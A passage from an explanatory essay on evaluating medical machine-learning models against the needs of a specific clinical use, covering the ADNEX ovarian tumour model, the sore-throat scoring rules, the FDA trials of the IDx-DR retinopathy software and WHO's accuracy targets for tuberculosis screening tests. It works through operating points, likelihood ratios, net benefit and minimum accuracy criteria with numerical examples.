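# Judging machine learning in health care by the needs of its use-case

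## What does it mean to judge a medical model by its use-case?

Machine-learning models in health care learn from past cases to estimate something about a new patient, such as whether a chest X-ray shows signs of tuberculosis or how likely a tumour is to be malignant. Developers usually report a model's quality as a general-purpose score, for example the percentage of cases it gets right. Judging a model by its use-case means calling it good or bad only for a specific clinical or public-health job, defined by who takes the test, where, who runs it, and what happens after the result. The job determines which measure of accuracy matters and what value is high enough.

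Few people would object to judging a medical model by its use-case, but the practical consequences are larger than they look. The same model, with the same accuracy, can be worth using in a hospital and do net harm in a screening campaign. Explaining why requires some terms.

### From a score to a decision

Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, called the model's operating point. Patients at or above it count as positive, and patients below it count as negative. Lowering the cut-off catches more of the people who are ill but also causes more false alarms.

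Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a real case. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a group of 894 women, with the cut-off at a probability of 10%, the counts were these:

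| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive (10% or more) | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Model negative (under 10%) | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition who test negative, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Prevalence is the share of all people tested who have the condition, which was very high in this group, at 49%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 414 of 578, or 72%. It starts from the test result, which the doctor has, whereas sensitivity and specificity start from whether the patient has the condition, which nobody knows yet when the result comes in.

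To fill in such a table, researchers need a way to find out who was really ill that is independent of the model. They use a reference standard, the best available method for deciding whether a person has the condition. For a tumour, this is usually a pathologist's examination of the tissue after surgery. Mistakes in the reference standard also make the table wrong, either by making the model's correct results look like mistakes or by hiding its real ones.

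The table describes results at a single cut-off, and all four counts change when the cut-off moves. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity over all possible cut-offs. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

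ADNEX's AUC of 0.91 is respectable, but a surgeon cannot tell from it whether to use the model, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If someone divided every ADNEX probability by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% cut-off for advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful.

### Where the cut-off comes from

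Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because this treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally serious, which they almost never are in medicine. The 10% cut-off for ADNEX instead rests on a medical judgement that operating properly on a malignant tumour does nine times as much good as an unnecessary advanced operation does harm. Anyone who accepts that judgement should accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

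The economist Charles Manski derives the general rule from the patient's welfare. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), Manski considers a doctor who must choose between treating and watching, where the treatment does not change whether the patient has the disease but does change how badly it goes. Treatment is the better choice once the probability of illness exceeds

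harm of treating a healthy person ÷ (harm of treating a healthy person + benefit of treating an ill one).

With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 9, this comes to 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, which is the ADNEX cut-off. The doctor therefore needs to know only whether a woman's risk is above or below 10%, not its exact value. If her true risk is 60% and the model estimates 90%, she has the same operation either way. If her true risk is 12% and the model estimates 8%, she gets the wrong operation, although the numerical error is much smaller. Manski complains that clinical research usually scores predictions in ways that are remote from decisions of this kind.

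The weights are a matter of judgement, and doctors disagree about them. When the ADNEX researchers consulted clinicians in several countries, the acceptable cut-offs ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% cut-off means accepting nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a 40% cut-off means accepting one and a half. So even when the job is narrowly defined, people can still disagree somewhat about the passing value.

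### The same test in two places

Of the 894 women, the model sent 414 to advanced surgery correctly and 164 unnecessarily. If we accept the nine-to-one judgement, the 164 unnecessary operations cancel the benefit of about 18 correct ones, leaving a net benefit equivalent to 396 correct operations. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have left the equivalent of 383, so the model does better, though by less than its AUC might suggest.

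Suppose a health service used a test with the same sensitivity and specificity to screen 10,000 women, of whom 100 have a malignant tumour, a prevalence of 1%. The test would find about 95 of the 100 but also raise about 3,530 false alarms among the 9,900 healthy women. The positive predictive value would drop from 72% to under 3%, or about 37 false alarms for every cancer found. If every positive result led to advanced surgery, and nine unnecessary operations did as much harm as one correct operation did good, the harm would cancel the benefit of about 392 correct operations. Only about 95 operations would be correct, so operating on nobody would be better.

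(The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity constant to isolate the effect of prevalence. In a real campaign they would probably shift as well, since people who come to screening tend to have earlier and milder disease than people already in hospital.)

No sensible screening programme sends people straight to surgery. In a draft specification for software that reads chest X-rays, the World Health Organization (WHO) defines a screening test as one that separates people likely to have tuberculosis from people very unlikely to have it, and adds that those who test positive should go on to further evaluation. In the ovarian example, 37 false alarms per cancer might be acceptable if a positive result led only to a cheap and harmless second test, but that rate is indefensible when the next step is surgery. Prevalence alone therefore doesn't determine whether a test is good enough, and a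 description of the use-case has to include the action that follows the result.

### What a use-case specifies

Medical device regulators have arrived at a similar list of things to specify. In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. It advises manufacturers to begin with the clinical objective, the existing standard of care, the environment, the workflow and the needs of users. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* (Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning, 2024) adds the physical constraints of small clinics. Together, the two documents give roughly the following list.

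- The population. Prevalence matters, and so does how ill people are. A malaria model finds patients with many parasites in their blood far more easily than patients with few, so a sensitivity measured in one group may not hold in another.
- The setting. Clinics stain their blood slides with different dyes, which changes the colours in the images, and even clinics that nominally follow the same protocol can differ a good deal.
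- The user. Somebody has to interpret the output and be able to overrule it, and a specialist and a patient at home will not do this equally well.
- The action after each result. This includes the negative results: a patient whom the test clears may go home untreated.
- The current standard of care, meaning whatever test or judgement the model would replace or assist.
- Limits on time, cost and power. For a field clinic these cover how long a result takes, how many patients the device can handle, whether it can run on the available electricity or a battery, its price, and how much computing it needs.

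A data set contains very little information about how a medical model will be used. A developer who downloads labelled images can quickly compute an AUC, but can't learn from them what a nurse will do with a positive result or what test the clinic uses today.

### The argument of Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning

Delahunt and colleagues make the longest argument for judging medical models by use-case. They are developers at Global Health Labs in Bellevue, Washington, where their group spent a decade building systems that diagnose malaria from microscope images of stained blood. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in April 2024.

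Judging a medical model by its use-case starts with whether it fits a clinic's existing protocols, staff, equipment and budget. Machine-learning researchers often overlook this. The 2022 preprint describes the resulting algorithms as elegant to a machine-learning researcher but "useless" to a clinician; the journal version softens this to "ill-suited for use". One of the paper's examples is malaria diagnosis. Many technical papers use thin blood films, which are convenient for image analysis because they contain a single layer of cells. Practical obstacles keep clinics from routinely diagnosing malaria this way, so a model could perform well on thin films and still not fit a clinic's routine.

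Clinicians will not lower the quality of care to adopt a new tool, so a model must do at least as well as current practice before anyone can deploy it. This is much harder than outperforming another model, which is the usual target in technical papers. The paper does not require every study to meet this standard, but it calls for researchers to know the standard and report how far they are from it, so that others can build on the work.

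Their last point is that development can only optimise what it measures. Training adjusts a model to improve a chosen number, and developers then keep the version that improves it most, so improvements that the number does not capture are easily lost. A team that scores its model on individual blood cells will make it better at labelling cells, but may never find out that the model misses most patients with light infections. The right measure therefore has to be in place while the model is being built, because a clinical trial at the end comes too late to guide development.

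The paper offers no controlled comparison between teams that worked from clinical requirements and teams that did not, and its general claims rely heavily on its authors' own experience. That experience is unusually relevant because outside groups have tested their systems in several field trials. Its authors consider these systems the most effective of their kind, yet report that they still fall short of what clinics need, so close attention to the use-case evidently does not guarantee a useful model. The weaker claim, that developers who neglect the use-case are unlikely to produce a useful model except by luck, still seems right.

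The paper does not discuss technologies that would change the structure of care, beyond noting that these need careful analysis. The omission matters because "at least as good as current practice" is a clear rule only where there is a practice to match. Where a village has no microscopist, current practice may be a guess from symptoms, or nothing, and a model well below expert standard could still save lives. It could also do harm if a health ministry took it as a reason never to send a microscopist. Working out which would happen requires comparing two whole systems of care, not just testing the model against a target taken from the existing one.

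### Official versions, and a disagreement about form

WHO backed this principle in 2021, before the malaria paper appeared, when it published *Generating evidence for artificial intelligence-based medical devices*, a framework for training, validating and evaluating them. A programme at Harvard Medical School that helped write the framework describes it as the first of its kind on the page *Global application of AI-based Medical Devices*. The programme says the framework is for developers, researchers and policy-makers, and covers everything from early development to surveillance after a product reaches the market. Delahunt and colleagues rely on it for the rule that developers must ground evidence of performance in the clinical use-case from the start, and they recommend it for machine learning in any branch of medicine.

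The regulators' 2026 draft is more specific about timing. IMDRF wants manufacturers to choose their metrics, and the values that will count as acceptable, at the planning stage, before they collect data. The draft, which is expressly not regulation, gives less help with which metrics to choose. An appendix lists common ones, including overall accuracy and the AUC, but doesn't link any of them to a clinical task.

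Researchers also disagree about what form a requirement should take. Van Calster and colleagues reject minimums such as "at least 90% sensitivity", though they grant that one sounds reasonable for a programme that wants to find at least 90% of cancers. Depending on the specificity and the prevalence, the same 90% could require very different cut-offs, and each cut-off implies a different view of how many false alarms are acceptable per detected cancer. They would rather fix that number first and then see whether the model does more good than harm. Delahunt and colleagues instead hold specificity at a clinical target, such as 90% for malaria diagnosis, and then make the model as sensitive as they can.

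The objection is sound against a minimum set without a particular use in mind. It is much weaker against one worked out for a stated prevalence and a stated next step, because that minimum already takes the exchange rate into account. A fixed minimum is also far easier for a developer to aim at and for a regulator to check. Whether a given minimum deserves trust depends on how it was derived.

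## How is a minimum accuracy derived from a clinical task?

To derive a minimum accuracy, researchers work out what happens to patients after a correct and an incorrect result, then decide how many errors of each kind are tolerable. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) gives step-by-step instructions for doing this. The instructions are for medical tests in general, but they apply equally well to machine-learning models. Before the study starts, researchers use them to set "minimally acceptable criteria", which are the lowest sensitivity and the lowest specificity that would justify using the test for its intended purpose.

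A minimum accuracy needs both a sensitivity and a specificity, because either one alone is trivial to reach. Lowering the cut-off until every patient counts as positive, for example, gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Requiring only that a test beat chance is too weak, since researchers usually know that it does before they begin an accuracy study. No single pair of values suits every use, even within one disease, which is why WHO publishes several sets for tuberculosis. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a test with a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of only 30%. Despite its low specificity, the test could be useful for deciding who needs a further examination, because it would spare 30% of healthy people that examination and miss one ill person in a thousand.

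### A worked case: sore throats in children

Korevaar and colleagues use the example of a 2015 study by Cohen and colleagues of children with sore throats. About a third of such children have a bacterial infection, group A streptococcus, which doctors treat with antibiotics. The rest have viral infections, which antibiotics don't treat. The symptoms overlap, so doctors find the two hard to tell apart. Cohen and colleagues wanted to know whether scoring rules that combine signs and symptoms could spare some children a throat swab.

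The first step is to describe the clinical pathway: the condition, the patients, the setting and the other tests available. The patients here were children aged 3 to 14 who had not yet had antibiotics and were seen in private paediatricians' offices. The paediatricians could already use a rapid test, which has high specificity but misses about 14% of infections, or send a swab for culture, which is the reference standard but can take 48 hours. French guidelines recommend testing every child, but doctors often prescribe antibiotics without testing.

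The next step is to identify the role of the new test. It may be used before an existing test to select who gets it (triage), after it to improve on its result (an add-on), or in place of it, or it may open a new pathway, as a new screening programme does. The accuracy required depends a good deal on this role. A triage test that rules out disease usually needs high sensitivity, because the patients it clears may get no further test. An add-on test generally needs higher specificity, since a positive result may lead straight to a risky treatment. A replacement should normally be at least as good as the old test in both sensitivity and specificity. The scoring rules were meant for triage. Children at low risk would go home without antibiotics, children at high risk would get them, and only those in between would have a swab.

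The third step is to estimate the prevalence, which Cohen and colleagues put at 35% based on earlier studies. As in the ovarian example, prevalence determines how many missed cases and false alarms a given accuracy produces.

The fourth step is to trace the consequences of each error. If the rule wrongly places a child at high risk, the child takes unnecessary antibiotics, which can cause side effects and contributes to antibiotic resistance. If it wrongly places a child at low risk, the child goes untreated, stays ill longer, and may infect others or develop complications such as rheumatic heart disease.

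Someone then has to weigh these errors against each other. Cohen and colleagues chose a sensitivity of 85%, based on published expert opinion that a strategy for sore throats should catch at least 80–90% of infections. They derived the specificity from a limit on prescriptions. At least 60 in every 100 children were getting antibiotics at the time, and the researchers wanted no more than 40 to get them. If 35 of the 100 are infected, a sensitivity of 85% means about 30 prescriptions go to children who need them. That leaves 10 for the 65 who don't, so the rule has to identify the other 55 as uninfected, a specificity of about 85%.

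| Of 100 children | Infected | Not infected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No antibiotics | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The minimally acceptable criteria were therefore 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. Anyone can check the reasoning and see how much the result depends on the inputs. If only 20 of the 100 children were infected, the same cap would leave 23 prescriptions for the 80 uninfected children, and a specificity of 71% would be enough. The two minimums also interact. A rule that caught all 35 infected children would have room for only 5 unnecessary prescriptions, so it would need a specificity of 92%. A rule with 100% sensitivity and 85% specificity would meet both criteria but lead to 45 prescriptions, which exceeds the cap.

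### How many patients it takes to show it

A poor test can look accurate in a small sample by chance. For example, a rule that catches only 80% of infections overall will still catch at least 36 of 40 infected children, an apparent sensitivity of at least 90%, about one time in thirteen. Korevaar and colleagues therefore require the whole confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data), not just the point estimate, to lie above the minimum for both sensitivity and specificity.

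The last step before the study is to calculate how many patients it needs. Cohen and colleagues skipped this because they were using an existing data set, so Korevaar and colleagues supply the calculation. If the rule's true sensitivity is 92%, the study needs 179 infected children to have a 90% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 85%. If the rule's true specificity is 95%, the study needs 76 uninfected children. Only 35% of children with sore throats are infected, so the study must enroll about 511 children (179 ÷ 0.35) to find 179 with the infection. Those 511 will include far more than 76 uninfected children.

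The size of the study depends heavily on how far the test is expected to exceed its minimum. If the true sensitivity is 88% instead of 92%, the same calculation shows that the study needs about 1,120 infected children and 3,200 children in all. Validating a model that barely exceeds the minimum therefore takes a very large study, and a developer with a few hundred images usually can't distinguish such a model from one that falls short.

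Cohen and colleagues tested six rules. Five fell short on sensitivity or specificity. The sixth had point estimates above 85% for both, but the confidence intervals extended below 85%, so the researchers concluded that none of the six was accurate enough to spare children a swab. They acknowledged that the sixth might have failed only because the study had too few patients. Korevaar and colleagues add that a test can also miss its criteria because they were too strict, or because it belongs elsewhere in the clinical pathway. A poor test can meet its criteria if the study is biased or has many missing results.

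### A general rule

For sore throats, the number of prescriptions served as a budget, but many clinical tasks have nothing similar. *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers* (Pepe, Janes and colleagues, 2016) offers a more general method. It starts from the same kind of threshold as Manski's, the probability of disease above which acting does more good than harm. Below, p is this threshold and r is the prevalence.

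The derivation is short if we count in odds, the number of ill people for each healthy one. Before the test, the odds are r ÷ (1 − r). Now keep only the people who test positive. A share of the ill equal to the sensitivity remains, along with a share of the healthy equal to one minus the specificity. The odds among the positives are therefore the starting odds multiplied by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). They have to reach at least p ÷ (1 − p), which rearranges to:

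sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) ≥ [(1 − r) ÷ r] × [p ÷ (1 − p)]

Statisticians call the left-hand side the positive likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more often ill people test positive than healthy people do.

In the ovarian screening example, the prevalence is 1% and advanced surgery is justified above a probability of 10%, so the right-hand side is 99 × 1/9, or 11. A test with 95% sensitivity would then need a specificity of at least 91.4%, meaning that at most 8.6% of healthy women could test positive. ADNEX at its usual cut-off has a ratio of about 2.7, far below 11, which explains why operating on every positive result did net harm in that example.

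In the group of 894 women already awaiting surgery, prevalence was 49%, and the same formula gives 0.12. Any informative test passes, because the average woman was well above the 10% threshold before anyone ran the model. The negative results need checking instead, because the surgeon should hold back only if a woman whom the model clears has a probability below 10%. This requires (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity to be at most 0.12. For ADNEX it is 0.07, which passes.

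The rule requires a value for p. Pepe and colleagues argue that researchers can often infer it from situations in which doctors already accept a similar action. In their example, described by Korevaar and colleagues, bowel cancer screening programmes already refer people for colonoscopy at some known probability of finding a cancer or its precursors. People who test positive on a new marker should have at least that probability. Alternatively, researchers can ask clinicians for the ratio of benefit to cost. Pepe and colleagues apply the method to recurrence of early colon cancer, breast cancers that appear between mammograms, and ovarian cancer screening. The method assumes that benefits and costs are fairly uniform across the people tested, which is a strong assumption when some of them are frail and others are not.

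The rule sets a minimum for the ratio but not for the sensitivity. In the ovarian example, a test with a sensitivity of 11% and a specificity of 99% also has a ratio of 11, but it would find only 11 of the 100 cancers among 10,000 women. Korevaar and colleagues suggest also limiting the number of people who must take the test to produce one positive result. That number is about 91 women for the test with 11% sensitivity and about 11 for the test with 95% sensitivity. The acceptable number depends on whether the test is a cheap blood sample or an expensive, invasive procedure.

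An earlier paper, *Design of early validation trials of biomarkers*, also ties the minimum accuracy to the stage of development. An early study should test for the accuracy that would justify moving to the next stage, even if it would not justify clinical use. This seems sensible for machine learning, where a first study on stored images rarely settles whether a clinic should use the model. Developers must still state their assumptions about prevalence and the consequences of errors.

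### Net benefit

Net benefit is a measure built on the same odds. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006. With n patients tested,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × [p ÷ (1 − p)]

The earlier comparison of ADNEX with advanced surgery for every woman, which weighed nine unnecessary operations against one correct one, was a calculation of this kind. The likelihood-ratio rule is the same as requiring net benefit to be above zero, the value for doing nothing. The condition on negative results is the same as requiring the model to have a higher net benefit than treating everybody. Net benefit also measures the size of the gain, which a pass mark doesn't.

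Doctors disagree about p, so researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, in a graph called a decision curve. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this in their 2024 guidance. For ADNEX, a sensible range would be the 5% to 40% that clinicians named as acceptable. If the model has a higher net benefit than both alternatives over the whole range, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision to use it. If it does so over only part of the range, the decision depends on the threshold, and the disagreement is worth settling.

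For the sore-throat figures, net benefit gives a much lower minimum specificity than the budget does. A paediatrician who considers antibiotics worthwhile for any child with more than a 20% chance of streptococcal infection would by default treat everyone when the prevalence is 35%. A rule with 85% sensitivity improves on treating everyone if its specificity is above about 32%, compared with the 85% that Cohen and colleagues required. At that minimum, the rule would lead to about 74 prescriptions per 100 children, more than the 60 that they were trying to reduce.

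Both calculations are valid. The budget has a public-health aim, which is to slow the spread of resistance by prescribing fewer antibiotics. The paediatrician's threshold accounts only for the child being treated, unless the paediatrician deliberately adds the harm to other people. Two competent teams could therefore start from the same task and publish very different minimums. A developer can't tell from a figure of 85% alone which aim it serves.

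In the teaching slides *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*, Kerr (2021) asks what would make a typical stated goal for a marker, "80% sensitivity and 90% specificity", reasonable. The answer again begins with the benefit of the action that the marker triggers, in this case a mammogram. In an editorial accompanying the paper by Pepe and colleagues, Vickers stressed the need to bring clinical considerations into the statistics, according to the podcast of the journal *Clinical Chemistry*.

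### A regulator's minimum: the IDx-DR trial

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have the eye examinations that doctors recommend. IDx-DR is primary care software that determines whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software analyses the pictures without a specialist looking at them. In April 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician's interpretation.

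*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the study behind the decision. The manufacturer paid for it, and the FDA advised on its design. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The staff who took the pictures had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic images and retinal scans of the same people. Three expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the images and scans. Results were complete for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease.

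| | Value the trial had to rule out | Published target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The published account reports that the system exceeded its targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the point estimates do. By the stricter standard of Korevaar and colleagues, specificity exceeds its target by a wide margin, but sensitivity falls short because the lower end of its confidence interval is 81.8%. The trial formally tested sensitivity and specificity against lower values, 75% and 77.5%, and established at the usual level of statistical confidence that sensitivity exceeds 75%.

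This was probably necessary in practice. If the true sensitivity is 87%, showing that it exceeds 85% with the trial's statistical error rates would take about 2,750 people with the disease, nearly fourteen times as many as the trial had. Still, anyone who quotes 85% as the accuracy the FDA required is quoting a target for the point estimate.

In a successor trial, reported in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) tested a version for a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina. Its sensitivity per eye was 79.6%, with a lower confidence limit of 75.1%. The trial again had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, so the system passed by a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers defend the lower sensitivity by arguing that the cheaper system will find more disease in total than the original if clinics use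 it on at least 1.07 times as many people. This is a fair argument in a country where so many people skip the examination, but it depends on uptake, which the trial did not measure.

The percentages in the 2018 trial also leave out 33 people whose pictures the software rejected as too poor to analyse, 10 of whom had the disease. Under the instructions, clinics should retest such patients or refer them to a specialist, so they can still be diagnosed. But how a study counts them can affect whether a system meets its minimum accuracy. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a 2026 study that used an ophthalmologist's examination as the reference standard, every sensitivity and specificity figure fell when the researchers included patients with missing or unusable pictures.

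### How the FDA's figures were justified

The public explanation for 85% and 82.5% is thin. The FDA's decision summary, reposted by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics as *IDx-DR*, describes them as "reflecting anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". The trial report uses almost the same words. Expected enrolment helps determine what a study can prove, but it has no bearing on what patients need.

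The 2024 report gives a fuller account but different figures. It puts the FDA's thresholds at 80% for both measures and attributes them to a Delphi process that the agency led with clinical experts from around the world. In a Delphi process, experts answer a series of questionnaires, seeing a summary of the group's answers between rounds, until their views converge. Subtracting margins of 5 and 2.5 percentage points gives the 75% and 77.5% that both trials had to rule out, so at least these lower values have a consistent origin in expert consensus.

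The FDA considered the consequences of errors, much as Korevaar and colleagues recommend. It noted in its summary that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a person whom the software misses could still be diagnosed at a later screening. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against a similar reference standard. On that evidence, a minimum sensitivity of 75% would be no lower than that of ordinary care.

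None of this leads to a specificity of 82.5%. If an unnecessary referral does a patient almost no harm, the likelihood-ratio rule would allow a much lower value. A stricter value may be justified because eye specialists have limited time and a screening test that refers nearly everybody is pointless. At the published targets and the trial's prevalence of 24%, about 60% of referred patients would have the disease, and a health service could reasonably require at least that proportion. But neither the trial report nor the FDA's summary includes this calculation.

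AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in 2022, detects more than mild diabetic retinopathy, as IDx-DR does, but it had to meet different acceptance criteria. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, these were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites the IDx-DR figures to support an 80% minimum for language models that sort patients' text messages. Those figures came from a consensus about eye disease, and there is no obvious reason to apply them to sorting messages.

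### Whose judgement?

All of these methods depend on a value judgement, usually made by doctors. Experts asked about the same disease don't necessarily agree. Cohen and colleagues settled on 85% sensitivity for streptococcal sore throat. In a survey that Korevaar and colleagues cite, 67 of 84 paediatricians were willing to miss no more than 5% of infections, which means a sensitivity of at least 95%. Under the same cap of 40 prescriptions, that would raise the required specificity to about 90%. Patients might choose differently, but they are rarely asked. According to the FDA's file on IDx-DR, the submission contained no specific information on patients' perspectives. Korevaar and colleagues suggest including patients or their advocates in some cases, which seems too cautious because patients bear the consequences of both kinds of error.

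A minimum accuracy can sometimes be based on existing practice instead of opinion. Doctors who want to rule out a blood clot in the lung without a scan commonly require that no more than 3% of the patients they clear go on to have a clot within three months. This limit matches the failure rate after a negative angiogram, an X-ray examination of the lung's blood vessels that doctors already trusted. A limit chosen this way is easier to defend than one based on opinion, but it still depends on whatever judgement first made 3% acceptable.

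The best reply to the objection is that choosing a cut-off always involves this judgement, stated or not, because every cut-off trades missed cases against false alarms at some rate. Many studies choose the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. This gives a percentage point of each the same weight, but the resulting trade-off between patients varies with prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, one missed case counts as much as 99 false alarms, while at 50% it counts as much as one. The rate therefore depends on who happened to be in the data set, and no doctor or patient agreed to it. Korevaar and colleagues note that cut-offs chosen this way are often clinically useless. An explicit ratio of nine to one may be wrong too, but a critic can challenge it and recalculate.

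Most accuracy studies do not state a minimum accuracy. Korevaar and colleagues cite an analysis by Ochodo and colleagues of 126 published studies, in which only 12% reported any statistical test of a hypothesis related to the study's aims and no more than 11% justified their sample size. Other surveys found that sample size was justified in 5% of accuracy studies in eight leading medical journals, and in 3% of those on depression screening and on eye disease. Without a minimum fixed in advance, authors can describe almost any result as promising. Pepe and colleagues report that researchers developing cancer markers rarely work towards justified targets.

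The 12% figure covers diagnostic tests in general and dates from 2013, so it doesn't measure what machine-learning researchers do today. *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images* (Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), written by a group that included FDA staff, still quotes it when describing how limited the evidence for medical AI is. Reporting standards have tightened since the 2013 analysis. Since 2015, STARD, the main guideline for publishing accuracy studies, has asked authors to state their hypotheses and explain how they chose their sample size.

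## Why does one disease need several accuracy standards?

Health services test people for tuberculosis for different reasons, and the minimum accuracy a test needs depends on the reason. A clinic may want to know which coughing patients need a laboratory test, while a screening team in a market looks for the disease in people who feel well. For screening alone, WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) gives three pairs of minimum accuracy values.

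A target product profile is a published list of the minimal and optimal features that a new product needs for a stated use. The tuberculosis list covers accuracy, price, training, time to result and the temperatures at which the test must work. WHO (2025) described the profiles as technology-agnostic when it announced them in August, so the same values apply to a mouth swab and to software that reads chest X-rays.

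WHO wants more screening because ordinary care misses many people with tuberculosis. In 2023 about 10.8 million people developed the disease, and health services diagnosed 8.2 million. National surveys find that about half of the people with confirmed tuberculosis in the community report no symptoms, so they have little reason to visit a clinic. Confirmatory laboratory tests usually cost too much to give to everyone, so health services need a cheaper screening test to decide who gets them.

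### Two goals for a screening programme

WHO's modellers worked backwards from two goals. The whole sequence, from screening to confirmatory test, should find at least 60% of the tuberculosis in the population, and 5% of the people sent for a confirmatory test should have the disease. The modellers then fixed either sensitivity or specificity and calculated what the other had to be, at prevalences from 1% down to 0.1%.

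The 5% goal exists because confirmatory tests make mistakes too. Researchers have evaluated these tests in groups where roughly that share of people had tuberculosis, and a positive result is less reliable in a group where fewer people have the disease. In WHO's illustration of 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis, the most accurate screening option leads to 12 diagnoses, 8 of them correct. The confirmatory test wrongly diagnoses about 4 of the roughly 200 healthy people who take it, or 2%. At that error rate, testing all 1,000 people without screening them first would produce about 20 wrong diagnoses, more than twice the number of correct ones.

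WHO offers no comparable reason for the figure of 60%.

### Three tests and a thousand people

Three kinds of test came out of the modelling. The short names in the table are simplifications of WHO's.

| Test | Minimal sensitivity and specificity | Optimal sensitivity and specificity | Highest acceptable price per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-round test, used alone | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% | $3 |
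| Sensitive test, used with a second screening test | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% | $2 |
| Specific test, used alone | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% | $2 |

The minimal values apply to populations with a prevalence as low as 1%, and the optimal values to populations with a prevalence as low as 0.25%. The prices are for tests of minimal accuracy; an optimal test of any kind should cost no more than $1.

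Suppose a team screens 1,000 people, of whom 10 have tuberculosis. The all-round test, at its minimal accuracy values, finds 9 of them and raises 198 false alarms among the 990 healthy people. The team therefore refers 207 people, and 4.3% of them have tuberculosis, slightly under the 5% that WHO says the test achieves. Reaching 5% would take a specificity of about 83%, so WHO has probably rounded. WHO describes its criteria as indicative rather than absolute.

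The sensitive test also finds 9 of the 10, but it flags 396 healthy people. Only about 2% of these 405 people have tuberculosis, so they need a second screening test before the confirmatory one. For the second step, WHO assumed a chest X-ray with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 70%. The X-ray flags about 8 of the 9 ill people and 119 of the 396 healthy ones. The team refers about 126 people, of whom 6% have tuberculosis. Reversing the order would give the same accuracy, but the team would have to X-ray all 1,000 people instead of 405.

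This multiplication assumes that the X-ray performs equally well whatever the first test found, which may not be true. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (2025) points out that the accuracy of a sequence depends on how much its tests respond to the same stages of disease and the same causes of false alarms. If both tests react to old lung scars, for instance, the X-ray will clear fewer healthy people than the calculation predicts.

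The specific test finds only 6 of the 10 people with tuberculosis, but it raises just 20 false alarms, so 23% of the 26 people the team refers have the disease. The confirmatory test then misses roughly one more case, so the programme finds 50% of the tuberculosis and falls short of WHO's goal. WHO made an exception for this test on the condition that it is cheap and simple enough to reach people whom current services miss.

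The exception makes sense if confirmatory tests are scarce. The 207 confirmatory tests that the all-round test uses per 1,000 people screened would be enough to follow up about 8,000 people screened with the specific test. Screening those 8,000 would pick out about 48 people with tuberculosis instead of 9. It would also cost up to $16,000 instead of $3,000 at WHO's maximum prices, and require reaching 7,000 more people. *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings* (Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that a less accurate diagnostic test can match or improve on current case detection if it is easy enough to get.

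A negative result from the specific test lowers a person's chance of having tuberculosis from 1% to about 0.4%, while a negative result from the all-round test lowers it to 0.13%. A programme using the specific test should therefore be careful about telling people that they are clear of tuberculosis.

### Rarer disease, and the standard of 2014

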